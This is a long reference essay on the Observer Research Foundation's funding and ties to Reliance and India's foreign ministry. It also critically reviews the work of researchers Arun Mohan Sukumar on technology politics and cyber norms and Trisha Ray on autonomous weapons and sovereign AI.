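# Technology researchers of the Observer Research Foundation and their later work in AI policy

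## The Observer Research Foundation and its technology programme

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) is a public policy think tank in New Delhi. Founded in September 1990, it employs about 120 people and has offices in Mumbai and Kolkata and branches for the Middle East and America. It began with economic reform and now also covers foreign policy, security, energy, cities and technology. Its technology researchers have written on rules for cyberspace, autonomous weapons and the governance of artificial intelligence. Among them, Arun Mohan Sukumar later took a post at Ashoka University, Trisha Ray at the Atlantic Council (a Washington think tank), Madhulika Srikumar at the Partnership on AI (a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups) and Shimona Mohan at the UN's disarmament research institute. These careers suggest that ORF may have trained India's voices on technology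 policy. Judging this requires reading the researchers' work, and it helps to know first what kind of institution ORF was and who funded it.

### Two accounts of the founding

ORF says it was founded in response to India's opening to the world economy, when the country needed an "independent forum" to examine its problems. It says it brought economists and policymakers together to present an agenda for reform. This account appears in ARCH India's *Observer Research Foundation (ORF)*, which copied it from ORF's website in August 2021.

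*Readiness and Reliance* (2019), a report in the Delhi magazine The Caravan, begins ORF's story with a newspaper. In 1986 the Indian Express published articles alleging that Reliance Industries, the conglomerate that Dhirubhai Ambani built, had manipulated its share price and evaded duties. Ambani wanted his own newspaper so he could respond. In late 1988 his son-in-law bought a struggling Bombay weekly, which became the Observer of Business and Politics and began printing in December 1989. Its first editor left within months to advise the new prime minister, whose government was unfriendly to Reliance, and Ambani replaced him with an editor he trusted, R.K. Mishra. Mishra later chaired ORF, according to Counterview's *Why Al Jazeera refuses to say who owns ORF* (2024). ORF's page on its trustees and founders links another founder member, Baljit Kapoor, to the Observer newspaper group.

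The two accounts are compatible. Reform-minded economists could have found the forum useful, and Ambani had his own reasons to fund it. When an interviewer asked how he managed his external environment, he replied that the government was the most important part of it, and that "selling the idea is the most important thing." Someone with that view could reasonably want a think tank.

### Who pays

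Reliance still funds much of ORF, though a smaller share than it once did. According to press reports, the company provided 95 per cent of the budget until 2009 and about 65 per cent by 2015. The evidence is better for later years, because ORF publishes a quarterly list of its domestic donors and a separate list of foreign ones. The last two rows below come from adding up the entries in those lists.

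| Period | Reliance gave | Reliance's share |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2009 | no figure | 95% of the budget (press reports) |
| 2015 | no figure | about 65% of the budget (press reports) |
| Calendar year 2017 | INR 183 million | 57% of domestic and foreign contributions |
| April 2021 to March 2022 | INR 145 million | 42% of domestic and foreign contributions |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | INR 225 million (about $2.7 million) | 41% of domestic and foreign contributions |

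The first two rows are not exactly comparable with the rest, because a budget is not the same as a list of contributions, but the decline in Reliance's share is clear. The share fell after 2017 because other donors arrived, and Reliance gave more rupees in 2024–25 than in 2017. The share also depends on whether foreign money is counted. Reliance supplied 61 per cent of the domestic money in 2024–25, but its share of the total was twenty points lower.

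In its list of domestic donations, ORF labels Reliance's money "core funding and general grant". It gives that label to only a handful of other gifts, including one from Coca-Cola in late 2022, and labels almost every other donor's money "project funding". Core funding pays for salaries and rent. It comes with no deliverable, so it probably interferes less with any single paper than a project grant does. But losing a core funder would threaten the whole institution in a way that losing a project would not, so in that respect ORF depends on Reliance more than the 41 per cent figure suggests.

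ORF's other donors include the Indian arm of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, which gave INR 85 million in 2024–25 and was the second-largest domestic donor. The Gates Foundation gave INR 191 million of the INR 295 million that ORF received from abroad between April 2025 and March 2026. Singh (2020), in *ORF too got China fund*, used figures from ORF's website to count INR 17.6 million from the Chinese consulate in Kolkata across 2016 and 2017. Publishing such figures counts in ORF's favour, since much of the case against it relies on its own disclosures.

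The more awkward donors for the technology researchers are the companies they write about. In the year to March 2018, when the technology team included some of the people this reference follows, Facebook's Indian subsidiary gave INR 27.6 million, about a tenth of all domestic contributions and more than the foreign ministry gave. Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Uber gave smaller sums that year. Lockheed Martin, the American arms maker, has been a regular donor since 2017, and General Atomics, which makes military drones, gave three times between 2020 and 2023. Reliance is also one of these donors, because it owns Jio, India's largest mobile operator. The technology companies were less important as donors by 2024–25, when Facebook, Google and Microsoft together gave about INR 17 million, or 3 per cent of the combined total.

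### The foreign ministry

The dispute also concerns the government. Since 2016 ORF and the Ministry of External Affairs have jointly run the Raisina Dialogue, an annual geopolitics conference in New Delhi. ORF's president curates it, according to *Dr Samir Saran* (Lowy Institute). ThePrint's *More visible & vocal* calls it India's answer to the Shangri-La Dialogue, the annual security conference in Singapore. According to The Caravan's *Parent Entity* (2020), ORF pays a large share of the cost and does a large share of the organising, while the ministry provides official standing and some funds. Through ORF, the article explains, the country's richest corporation subsidises a prominent event in Indian diplomacy while having strong reasons to want the government's goodwill.

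The same article traces Dhruva Jaishankar's move to ORF. In 2017, when he worked at the think tank Brookings India, he told the magazine's reporter that he kept a firewall between his work and his father, S. Jaishankar, who was then foreign secretary. As evidence, he said his father had never spoken at Brookings India. S. Jaishankar became foreign minister in May 2019, and Dhruva joined ORF that September to direct its new American initiative. In January 2020 the minister appeared at an ORF launch for a book co-written by ORF's president, Samir Saran, and both Jaishankars spoke at that month's Raisina Dialogue.

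The ministry gave ORF INR 52 million in 2023–24, a sixth of domestic contributions, and INR 15.5 million the year after, about 4 per cent. These sums are modest, so if the ministry influences ORF, it is more likely to do so through access than through grants, because a think tank that co-hosts the minister every year has reason not to embarrass him. ORF's ties with the ministry and Reliance have continued. In September 2025 the foreign minister spoke at an event in New York that, according to Reliance Foundation's *‘India Day’ events in UNGA week, spotlight innovations for the Global South* (2025), the company's charitable arm organised with ORF and the UN in India. In May 2026 Reliance Foundation (2026) released a joint study with ORF of development work in 3,000 villages.

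ORF says it is independent, The Caravan reports. Donor lists can't settle the matter because they don't identify projects or include drafts. Urvashi Sarkar, who reported the magazine's two articles, makes a broader charge in *Think tanks in India and the United States*, writing that the same Indian businesses fund think tanks in both countries and that Delhi's foreign policy institutes usually endorse closer ties with Washington. That sort of influence would work through the selection of people and topics, so no one would need to edit a paper.

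How much this should worry a reader depends on the subject. A paper on telecoms, data protection or the liability of online platforms directly concerns the interests of ORF's funders. One on how states should behave in cyberspace concerns the foreign ministry's positions more than Reliance's business. Arms manufacturers have an interest in work on autonomous weapons. These interests don't make an argument wrong, but readers can use them to decide where to check for arguments that were left out.

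### What the technology staff do

In the late 2010s, ORF's Cyber Initiative handled internet and technology policy, and Ray and Srikumar both worked in it. The Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology now covers much of the subject. Its director, Sameer Patil, is listed as a contributor in the World Economic Forum's *Observer Research Foundation (ORF)*. ORF files some older work under the centre, including Ray's paper on autonomous weapons and her brief on AI norms. It is unclear whether ORF formally merged the two units.

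The centre studies technology alongside nuclear weapons, outer space and terrorism, and AI was a small part of its work for most of its history. A list of that work up to about autumn 2024 contains 34 issue briefs, two of which have AI in the title. The others cover subjects such as quantum computing, the dark web, drones on the Pakistan border and laboratory safety.

An issue brief is a short policy paper on one question. Occasional papers are longer and closer to academic articles. Special reports vary more and include some of the work closest to government. For example, Ray, Patil and Shravishtha Ajaykumar wrote recommendations to the electronics and IT ministry on the draft data protection bill of 2022, and Ray reported on a dialogue on cyber issues between India and the Southeast Asian states. The lightest format is the short online essay, which ORF calls Expert Speak.

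Conferences are the other main product. CyFy, ORF's annual conference on technology, security and society, is smaller and more specialised than the related Raisina Dialogue. The 2021 and 2022 issues of its journal, *Digital Debates*, carry the names of Ray and Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, a specialist in space and nuclear security. Unlike a paper, an event like this gives a young researcher a reason to write to officials and company executives and an occasion to meet them.

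The foundation's staff grades, which recur in the careers that follow, are job titles, not university fellowships. A junior fellow is an early-career researcher, often a year or two out of a master's degree, who assists on larger projects and also publishes under their own name. An associate fellow has a few years' experience and a recognised subject. A fellow is an established researcher who sets their own agenda and may run a programme. Someone who rises from junior fellow to fellow has therefore learned much of the work at the foundation, unlike someone hired as a fellow.

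AI has since become a much larger part of ORF's output. By January 2026 its website listed 314 items under the topic, across every format and several languages. Of the 28 newest, dated 11 November 2025 to 16 January 2026, 24 are Expert Speak essays, two are commentaries by Saran, and two are long-form works, a special report and an issue brief. Eleven of the 28 are in Marathi or Bengali, several of them translations of English pieces in the same batch. ORF publishes a lot for a general policy audience, and its researchers get plenty of practice at writing short pieces.

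In the issue brief, *DeepSeek and Global AI Innovation* (November 2025), Anulekha Nandi and Shreya Balasubramani use the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to examine sovereignty, competition and dependency. In *Beyond Chips, Data Centres Lies India's AI Opportunity* (December 2025), Saran argues that India's opportunity lies outside the hardware race. In *Advancing 'AI for All'* (January 2026), Arshia Roy presents wide access to AI as a strategic opportunity for India in 2026. All three pieces focus on national advantage, as one would expect from an institution that works mainly on foreign policy.

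### Three terms from diplomacy

A *norm* is a shared expectation of how states should behave. It need not be legally binding. One example is the expectation that no state will use cyber operations to damage another's power grid or hospitals in peacetime. A state that breaks a norm faces criticism and perhaps retaliation, but is not taken to court. Diplomats often turn to norms when they cannot agree on a treaty. Sceptics object that, without a penalty, a norm restrains only states that already intended to follow it.

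A *middle power* is a state, such as India, South Korea or Indonesia, that has significant regional influence but cannot set global rules alone. The label fits India loosely, given its size and nuclear weapons. It is useful because it describes the position of a state that has to live with technologies and rules shaped by larger powers. Such a state gains influence mainly by building coalitions or joining negotiations early.

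One such forum is a *group of governmental experts*, a UN body whose members are experts nominated by states. The name can confuse because two separate processes have used it. The General Assembly set up a series of small groups on cyberspace between 2004 and 2021, the last with 25 members, and the 2015 group agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour. The group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, meaning weapons that can detect, select and engage targets without human intervention, first met in Geneva in 2017. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particularly harmful arms, and is open to every state that has joined the treaty. Both processes work by consensus, so a single government can block a result. Sukumar's work is mostly about the cyberspace process, and Ray's early work is about the weapons process.

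## How states manage technology: the work of Arun Mohan Sukumar

Arun Mohan Sukumar, a lawyer by training, headed ORF's Technology Initiative from 2015 to 2019, according to Founding Fuel's *About the author*. Penguin, which published his first book in November 2019, gives him the same title. The Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, in *Discussion of Indian Cyber Security Policy with Arun Mohan Sukumar*, called him head of ORF's Cyber Initiative, which was probably the same team under another name. Carnegie Endowment's *A Political History of Technology in India* (2020) describes him as the initiative's former head, so he had left by February 2020. In 2017, while at ORF, he joined a group that India's National Security Advisor had set up on rules of conduct for states and businesses in cyberspace.

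He earned a master's degree and a doctorate at the Fletcher School, Tufts University's international affairs school in Massachusetts. He then worked at Leiden University in the Netherlands, first as a post-doctoral fellow in its Hague Program on International Cyber Security (EU Cyber Direct's *Arun Sukumar*) and later as an assistant professor. He is now an assistant professor of international relations at Ashoka University, a private university near Delhi, according to Ashoka University's *Arun Sukumar*. He had moved there by February 2025.

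### Telling citizens what to think of machines

Sukumar's *Midnight’s Machines* (2019) is a political history of technology in India since independence. Its subject is less the machines than what governments told people about them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every prime minister since 1947 wanted a modern country and saw technology as a way to get one.
2. They also worried about what machines would do to people, who might lose their jobs or become "enslaved" to technology.
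3. The state mostly failed to develop the technology at home.
4. So governments made themselves the judge of which machines citizens should welcome, and their rhetoric helped to hide the failure.

As a result, officials gave Indians contradictory advice, asking them to develop a scientific temper and marvel at space launches, but also to admire *jugaad* (frugal improvisation) and think small.

The computer is the clearest case. India tried to build its own computers and failed. In the 1970s the government disparaged computers as expensive machines that destroyed jobs. In the 1980s it changed its mind and urged people to accept them, but met fierce resistance. Sukumar thinks this was unsurprising. The government had spent years warning workers about computers and couldn't expect them to forget the warning when its policy changed.

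But the example also shows that the thesis involves two motives, real concern for workers and embarrassment about not being able to build the technology. In an interview with The Wire, Sukumar discussed motives ranging from the philosophical and moral to the political. The reversal is hard to explain if job losses were the real worry, since computers threatened clerical work in the 1980s at least as much as before. It makes sense if jobs were mainly an excuse and the government later decided it wanted computers. But a new leader with different beliefs would also explain it, and the sequence of events alone can't show which explanation is right.

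Other episodes in the book support the less flattering reading. *India's Tryst with Technology* (Perur, 2020) retells the story of a solar cooker that government scientists built in the early 1950s. A newspaper reported that Nehru, the first prime minister, had eaten vegetables steamed in it, and it was briefly a sensation. It proved impractical, and according to Sukumar, embarrassments like this led scientists to avoid products for mass use.

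In 1961 the Planning Commission invited E.F. Schumacher, the economist who later wrote *Small is Beautiful*. He advised India to drop its five-year industrial plans and have everyone plant a tree a year for five years. Nehru's advisers rejected the idea. In the 1970s Indira Gandhi's government took up his ideas about small-scale "appropriate" technology, which Sukumar calls "exactly the narrative Indira's government needed to cover up its failure to industrialise". He adds that the counterculture associated with these ideas brought computing closer to individuals in America, but in India it helped bureaucrats keep everyday technologies away from people.

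The book won the Ramnath Goenka Award for non-fiction. In *Technology and government*, Chakravarty praised its storytelling and extensive research. Two reviewers had more serious complaints.

Khan (2020), in *A Mechanical History of India*, admires the archival work and calls the book remarkable, but finds that it "trades analytical substance for insights". He wanted to know how ideas, interests and social change combine to produce policy, and thinks the book hardly addresses this. The computer example suggests he is right. Explaining the reversal would require identifying which ministries and companies wanted computers by the 1980s, which workers resisted and what bargaining power each had, because "the state" is too broad a category to explain why policy changed. Even without explaining the causes, the book could still be accurate in describing a pattern of governments instructing citizens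 about machines.

In his Swarajya review, also titled *Midnight's Machines*, Aravindan Neelakandan thinks Sukumar handles the Nehru and Indira Gandhi years well but then forces the two main parties into a binary. In this binary, the Congress party fears technology as a "corruptor" of society, while the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) of the current prime minister, Narendra Modi, embraces it as a "disruptor". Neelakandan objects that Sukumar bases his account of Modi's outlook on a few remarks by the nationalist leader Madan Mohan Malaviya. He also thinks Sukumar leaves out other thinkers in Modi's tradition, some of them cautious about machines, and gives little space to A.P.J. Abdul Kalam, the missile scientist whose book *India 2020* set out a national programme for technology.

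Neelakandan's best evidence comes from the book itself. Sukumar writes that the Sangh, the family of Hindu nationalist organisations to which the BJP belongs, has no particular affinity for technology, and that one of its economic groups finds Modi frustrating on the subject. If so, enthusiasm for technology belongs to Modi more than to his movement, and the binary is too simple. Neelakandan's further claim, that the book is an attack on the BJP packaged with a fair assessment of Congress, is much weaker, because the book accuses Indira Gandhi, a Congress prime minister, of covering up economic failure. Sukumar's main thesis doesn't need the binary, since a prime minister who tells citizens to embrace technology is managing their opinions just as much as one who warns them off it.

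### Why states avoid cyber treaties

At Leiden, Sukumar moved from studying how a government manages its own citizens to studying technology that no government can manage alone. In *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, Sukumar, Broeders and Kello (2024) ask why states facing increasingly sophisticated cyber operations don't sign a treaty about them. By the definition they use, a formal organisation has a founding treaty or charter and a permanent secretariat, while an informal one has neither and can produce only non-binding guidelines. The six UN expert groups on cyberspace were informal in this sense, and four of them agreed on a report.

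They give two causes. One is rivalry in a world with several centres of power. Russia began asking the UN to regulate "information weapons" in 1998. The United States thought it was ahead and didn't want binding limits on its operations, and Western governments suspected that "information security" meant censorship. Negotiations reduced the Russian proposals to a group of experts who would examine concepts. States such as India, which belong to neither camp, can side with each in turn. In 2018 the General Assembly voted for both a sixth expert group and a working group open to all members, with almost identical mandates.

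Sukumar and his co-authors try to explain why Russia and China, which wanted a treaty, kept coming to meetings that couldn't produce one. They argue that Russia cares less about legal form than about having more institutions in which America is one voice among several. A former Russian negotiator compared norms to wine, which people judge by the drink, not the bottle. China, they think, uses informal norms to win support for its idea of "cyber-sovereignty", meaning more state control over the internet.

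The other cause is the power of companies and technical bodies, which own or run much of the internet and often set the working rules before diplomats do. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group for controlling sensitive exports, restricted "intrusion software". Companies and researchers showed that the wording also covered ordinary security testing, and four years later the members added exemptions. Insurers at Lloyd's of London have written their own definition of a cyber operation to exclude state-backed attacks from their policies. Microsoft complicates the argument that powerful companies push towards informal rules, because it promoted voluntary norms in 2013 but called for a binding "Digital Geneva Convention" in 2017.

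In the more original part of the article, Sukumar and his colleagues argue that informality lasts because of how negotiators write norms. Since 2013, every agreed UN expert report has put "norms, rules and principles" in a single section, and the norms borrow the vocabulary of international law. A government can therefore hint at its view of the law without committing itself, and companies and NGOs can discuss legal questions that might be closed to them in formal negotiations.

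I find the account of origins more convincing than the account of persistence.

A documented sequence of proposals and votes supports the claim about origins. The claim about persistence rests on drafting habits, and the authors say the mechanism needs empirical study. Cybercrime is also hard to reconcile with both causes, because the same rival powers negotiated a binding cybercrime convention in the same years, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. The authors, writing while those talks were under way, treat them as proof that informal groups can lead to treaties. That seems right, but it means that rivalry and strong companies don't rule a treaty out. What a treaty would restrict probably matters more, since a cybersecurity treaty would bind the signatories' own spies and soldiers, while a cybercrime convention is aimed mostly at criminals.

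The Dutch foreign ministry funded this research, and the Dutch government promoted one of the informal commissions the article discusses. Readers who check ORF's donors have reason to check this one too, although the authors say that lasting informality is not necessarily desirable.

### When companies choose for themselves

Broeders, Sukumar and colleagues (2025) extend the point about companies in *Digital corporate autonomy*. The title refers to a technology company's economic and political power to choose whether to comply with, negotiate or refuse government demands. Theories of economic rivalry between states tend to leave out this power and treat companies as tools of their home governments. Companies have it because they own infrastructure or occupy positions in supply chains that states can't easily replace, and because informal arrangements between states leave them room to bargain.

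The war in Ukraine is one case. Microsoft moved Ukrainian government data to data centres elsewhere in Europe free of charge, a service worth about $540 million. As far as the authors know, Washington didn't ask for this. SpaceX provided Starlink satellite internet, which Ukraine's army came to depend on, and then restricted its use at least three times. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, refused to enable Starlink near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet because he feared escalation. SpaceX also pressed the American government into agreeing to pay $145 million for the service.

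The other case is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding to restrict exports of chipmaking technology to China. ASML said it would comply, but only with the letter of the agreement, and Chinese customers hurried to buy its older machines before the Dutch licensing rules took effect. Dutch officials told the Americans to contact ASML directly if they wanted sales to stop sooner.

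These cases show that the companies had bargaining power, but they are weaker evidence of when a company will act apart from its home state. Microsoft acted without instructions but did what Washington would have wanted, and ASML complained but complied. Starlink's restrictions are the only clear divergence, and they depended heavily on one man's control of the company. The definition of autonomy is part of the problem, because if complying and refusing both count, almost nothing a company does could be evidence against the idea. By the paper's own account, infrastructure and informality explain why companies are able to intervene in a war but not why they do. One study it cites makes a more testable claim, that companies at the centre of global supply chains are more likely to resist their governments because they have more to lose.

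### Two pieces on AI

AI is a small part of Sukumar's work. Leiden University's *Arun Sukumar* lists nine publications from 2016 to 2024, two of which discuss AI. Those two are mainly about cybersecurity, and neither deals with the control or alignment of advanced AI systems.

Sukumar (2022), in *‘Responsibility to Detect?’*, asks whether automated threat detection changes what international law expects a state to notice. Under the principle of due diligence, a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights, as the International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. The word "knowingly" is difficult. A state can have actual knowledge, for example from a credible warning, or constructive knowledge, meaning that it should have known.

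Neither works well for cyberattacks. Attackers usually compromise computers long before they use them, when their motives and targets are still unclear. By the time a government has actual knowledge, stopping the attack may mean disrupting its own networks. Proving that the government should have known earlier is also very hard, because networks are spread across cloud providers and no single operator sees the whole network.

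Automated detection could narrow this gap. Sukumar's main example is ASTRID, a pilot project with EU support. It collects security records from every part of a network, uses machine learning to look for unusual behaviour, alerts human administrators and suggests remedies. His legal argument starts from due diligence, which requires states to take reasonable measures. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has said that states must keep up with technological change in judging what is reasonable. Sukumar argues that once early detection is feasible, states can less easily plead ignorance, and their duty might grow from stopping attacks to monitoring networks and preventing them.

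The conclusion holds only if due diligence binds states in cyberspace, and Sukumar notes that states disagreed about this in 2022. The Netherlands said it did, while Singapore wanted more clarity about the degree of knowledge required. Sukumar also warns that attackers could corrupt the training data, that repressive governments could use detection as a pretext for surveillance, and that poorer countries may not be able to afford detection. If knowledge triggers the duty, a government that installs better detection also takes on more obligations than one that doesn't look, unless the law penalises not looking. Sukumar's argument needs that penalty, which is the part states have been least willing to accept.

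Sukumar credits the paper's title to "The Responsibility to Inspect", an article on due diligence that ORF published on its website in July 2016, when he was running its technology programme.

In *The middleware dilemma of middle powers*, Sukumar (2023) examines a choice facing countries that want AI services but lack money and skilled workers. "Middleware" here means public digital infrastructure that lets outside developers reach government-held data, usually through application programming interfaces (APIs), code that lets programs exchange information. Opening the data helps companies train AI models for health care or education, but it also gives attackers a way into the databases and the services that rely on them.

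He compares health data in three countries:

| Country | How it opens health data | The weakness Sukumar sees |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | APIs join up scattered national records, and local governments can build services on them | Local bodies may not test their own APIs properly |
| Singapore | A public portal offers more than 100 health datasets, with non-binding guidelines for AI developers | It relies on companies to regulate themselves, which poorer states could not safely copy |
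| India | The state plans common standards for records, consent and access | Officials control the design and may ignore outside warnings |

The pandemic sped this up. Brazil had planned to test its health data network in one province in March 2020, but instead used it nationwide to share information about the virus.

The dilemma is real, but the chapter is stronger on ordinary data security than on AI. Its examples of harm are attacks on health and identity systems, such as the 2018 theft of patient records in Singapore. It gives no case of an attacker using an API to corrupt a public AI service. The closest evidence is a study of 360 applications that used commercial machine-learning APIs, which found that developers often called the wrong API or misread its results. Attackers could exploit such careless engineering. Sukumar discloses that he volunteers, though not on health data, for iSPIRT,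 a non-profit that builds some of India's digital infrastructure.

He expects middle powers to respond by seeking help from stronger states, as India has through the Quad (its grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia), or by promoting norms on AI security. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) also recommends that middle powers work together, but Sukumar worried about attacks on AI services, while the newer concern is how leaps in AI models affect everyone's cybersecurity. Chatham House describes an American response to this concern, an executive order asking AI developers to voluntarily let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release. This approach fits Sukumar's work on informality better than his work on middleware.

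## Human accountability and sovereign AI: the work of Trisha Ray

Trisha Ray studied journalism in Delhi and security at Georgetown University, then worked at the Asia Society Policy Institute in Washington, where she wrote about AI policy in Asia and India's security ties with the United States. By December 2018 she was a junior fellow in ORF's Cyber Initiative. She later became a fellow and deputy director of the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Trisha Ray*. She also chaired CyFy, ORF's technology conference, according to the Atlantic Council's *Trisha Ray*. She left some time after co-writing ORF's recommendations on the 2022 data protection bill, and by February 2025 she was writing for the Atlantic Council. She is now an associate director and resident fellow at its GeoTech Center, which works on new technologies and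 data.

### The case for autonomous weapons

Most writing about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in the late 2010s concerned the United States and China. Ray (2018), in *Beyond the ‘Lethal’ in Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, asked what middle powers such as India, South Korea, Indonesia and the Philippines might want from them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Middle powers have military problems of their own, including contested borders, fighting in their own cities and long coastlines.
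2. Autonomous systems can help with these problems at a lower cost in lives.
3. The most powerful states will go on developing such weapons whatever others want. Twenty-six countries had called for a ban, but four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had rejected one, and China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, not their development.
4. Middle powers should therefore prepare for these weapons, and keeping humans accountable for them will mostly help the mission.

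The accountability principle comes from the 2018 report of the UN's group of governmental experts on these weapons. Under it, people remain responsible at every stage, from development to use, and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. Ray considers it the most important of the group's guidelines because the laws of war can hold states and some individuals responsible, but not a weapon.

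One of Ray's examples is South Korea, which expected to lose 13 million people by 2060 and has a border with an estimated 1.1 million mines. Machines could patrol where soldiers are scarce or at risk. India has plenty of border guards, but they work in terrible conditions. In the Philippines, the battle for Marawi displaced 98 per cent of the city's people. Ray imagines a different kind of urban battle, in which surveillance drones map the city and mark hospitals and schools for protection, armed drones shield the troops from attack, and unmanned vehicles carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. India also has a harbour defence system that can detect intruders but not act against them. An autonomous version could send armed drones to investigate and fire warning shots, but Ray would leave any lethal decision to a person because a machine can't weigh the diplomatic consequences.

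Mapping a city, clearing mines, delivering supplies and watching a border all involve autonomy, but none requires a lethal autonomous weapon that chooses and attacks human targets. A ban on such weapons could leave most of the benefits Ray lists untouched. She calls surveillance and detection the "low-hanging fruits" of border security, which supports autonomous systems more than autonomous weapons.

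The third premise is also weaker than it looks. The great powers' refusal makes a universal ban unlikely, but other states can make treaties without them. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines went ahead without the United States, Russia, China or India.

Some of the paper's figures need checking. It lists two working minesweepers in the Indian navy in one place and none in another. It dates 529 suicides and 491 combat deaths among Indian border guards to 2012–2018, while Ray's later essay on the subject gives the same numbers for 2001–2016. These slips don't affect the main argument, but readers should check the original data before reusing the figures.

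### The sentry gun

Ray's main example of human accountability in practice is the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun on the border with North Korea. In one mode, it alerts an operator and waits for permission to fire, while in the other it can fire without permission. It can also issue spoken warnings and recognise signs of surrender, such as raised arms, although Ray's source for this is a Samsung demonstration video. After criticism of the autonomous mode, South Korea required an operator to make every decision to fire.

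This arrangement puts a human *in the loop*, meaning that the gun does not fire until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon finds, selects and attacks targets unless a person stops it. The difference matters most when the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off by a failed radio link, because only the gun with a human on the loop still fires.

Keeping a human in the loop still saves manpower, because one operator can control several guns. Ray thinks that a human on the loop would allow a faster response and might deter incursions, though she calls such a system "fraught with ethical issues". She treats both as ways of building in accountability, but a person can be accountable for a weapon without controlling it. An army could satisfy a narrow reading of the UN principle by naming an officer to answer for every shot from an unsupervised gun, but that would not prevent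 wrongful deaths.

### Cities and nuclear weapons

The difference between accountability and control matters most in cities. Ray says accountability is more essential there than in a militarised zone, but also harder to achieve. Operators would face so many decisions that approving each one could lead to deaths, so she suggests that skilled operators supervise instead of deciding.

This is a large concession, since it allows the weaker form of control in the places where mistakes are most likely to kill civilians. It also may not solve the problem, because an operator who has no time to approve every strike probably has no time to veto the bad ones. Holding that operator responsible afterwards would mean punishing them for a decision they had no real chance to make.

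Ray accepts that machine learning was not yet reliable enough for a fully autonomous system in a city. As evidence of progress, she cites researchers at Sony who trained an image-recognition system to 75 per cent accuracy in about four minutes, a speed record. But a system that mislabels one image in four is poor evidence that a drone could tell a fighter from a bystander.

Pakistan relies partly on tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range and meant for the battlefield, to deter a rapid Indian invasion. Ray suggests that a network of surveillance systems and armed autonomous units could "potentially eliminate" these weapons before Pakistan used them.

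She doesn't discuss how Pakistan might respond to such a threat. A commander who expects to lose his nuclear weapons within minutes has a reason to fire them first. His government has a reason to disperse them and let junior officers decide when to launch, which makes accidents more likely. India would also need to find nearly all of them, since one surviving weapon could destroy an Indian armoured column or do greater damage. She concludes that autonomous border systems could help to prevent and de-escalate conflicts. That is plausible for a camera that spots infiltrators early, but much less so for a machine that searches for nuclear weapons.

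Ray cautions that her argument applies only to democracies transparent enough for citizens to hold the state accountable for unnecessary deaths, because other governments have less reason to reduce them. Her later work shows how demanding this condition is, since citizens can't easily hold a government accountable for deaths it doesn't acknowledge. In a footnote to her 2020 essay, she reports that India's home ministry counted 37 civilian deaths in Kashmir in 2018, while a local civil society coalition counted 160.

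### Advice to India, and the UN talks

Ray made three recommendations to India in 2018. The armed forces should work with universities to train people in both AI and military operations. Each service should set up a Futures Command, modelled on the American army's, to plan long-term purchases and build ties with private manufacturers. Each command should have a committee on human accountability, which would set rules on lethal force outside wartime and require an analysis of how each AI system could fail.

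The failure analysis is the most useful of these ideas, because it would make the military look for faults before buying. The committee's placement is less satisfactory, because it would sit inside the organisation that acquires the weapons, with no outside body to overrule it. India has also not signed the protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to review new weapons, so the internal check would matter more there than in many other countries.

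Ray turned to diplomacy in *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*, a 2020 essay for the Indian magazine Seminar. She divided governments into absolutists, who want a complete ban; laissez-faireists, who think existing law is enough; and regulators, who would allow development under rules. She put India among the regulators. Its security problems and young AI industry give it reasons to keep its options open, and as a democracy it has to answer to its public. In a 2019 Ipsos poll, 50 per cent of Indian respondents supported fully autonomous weapons, the highest share in any country surveyed, and 37 per cent opposed them.

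The categories overlap. Chile appears among the absolutists but also co-wrote a regulators' proposal for a binding agreement on "meaningful human control". India also fits its category poorly. Ray reports that it warned against "premature" prohibitions and preferred light regulation. In 2019 it also described autonomous weapons as systems that learn and adapt to unfamiliar situations. She compares this description to Britain's definition and says that weapons meeting the British definition exist only in science fiction. India's preference for light rules on weapons that barely exist puts it close to the laissez-faire camp.

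India's later voting supports this reading. In December 2023 it was one of four states to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which 152 states supported, although India also wanted to keep the subject in the expert group in Geneva. That year the group received a new mandate to draft elements of an agreement, which left open whether the agreement would be binding. By the end of 2025 its members had not agreed on a text, and their deadline was the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Because the group works by consensus, any major military power can block a ban there, much as Ray expected.

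### Measuring AI powers

At the Atlantic Council, Ray has written more about national AI strategies. Much of this work concerns *sovereign AI*, a state's effort to control the computing power, data, models and talent its AI depends on. Governments want this control to protect sensitive data, keep more of the economic benefit at home and have systems that work in their own languages.

In *The new playbook for AI leadership*, Ray, Pan and Brens (2026) propose a framework for comparing countries as AI powers and apply it to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The framework has five pillars, each with three metrics. They score each metric from 1 ("very limited") to 5 ("leading"), average the metrics within each pillar and add up the five averages, for a maximum of 25. The UAE scores 17.5, an average of 3.5 per pillar, which makes it an "advanced" AI power, one step below "frontier".

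| Pillar | Strength in the UAE | Weakness in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic vision | A national AI strategy since 2017, within plans that run to 2071 | Uncertainty from balancing the United States and China |
| Governance capacity | An AI minister and more than 50 chief AI officers | Ethical guidelines without enforcement |
| Human capital | New visas to attract skilled workers | 22nd of 24 countries for concentration of AI talent |
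| Innovation ecosystem | More than 5,600 start-ups | Heavy reliance on government-linked money |
| Industrial capacity | 414 megawatts of data centres, with a cluster of 1,000 megawatts planned | Scarce water and growing demand for electricity |

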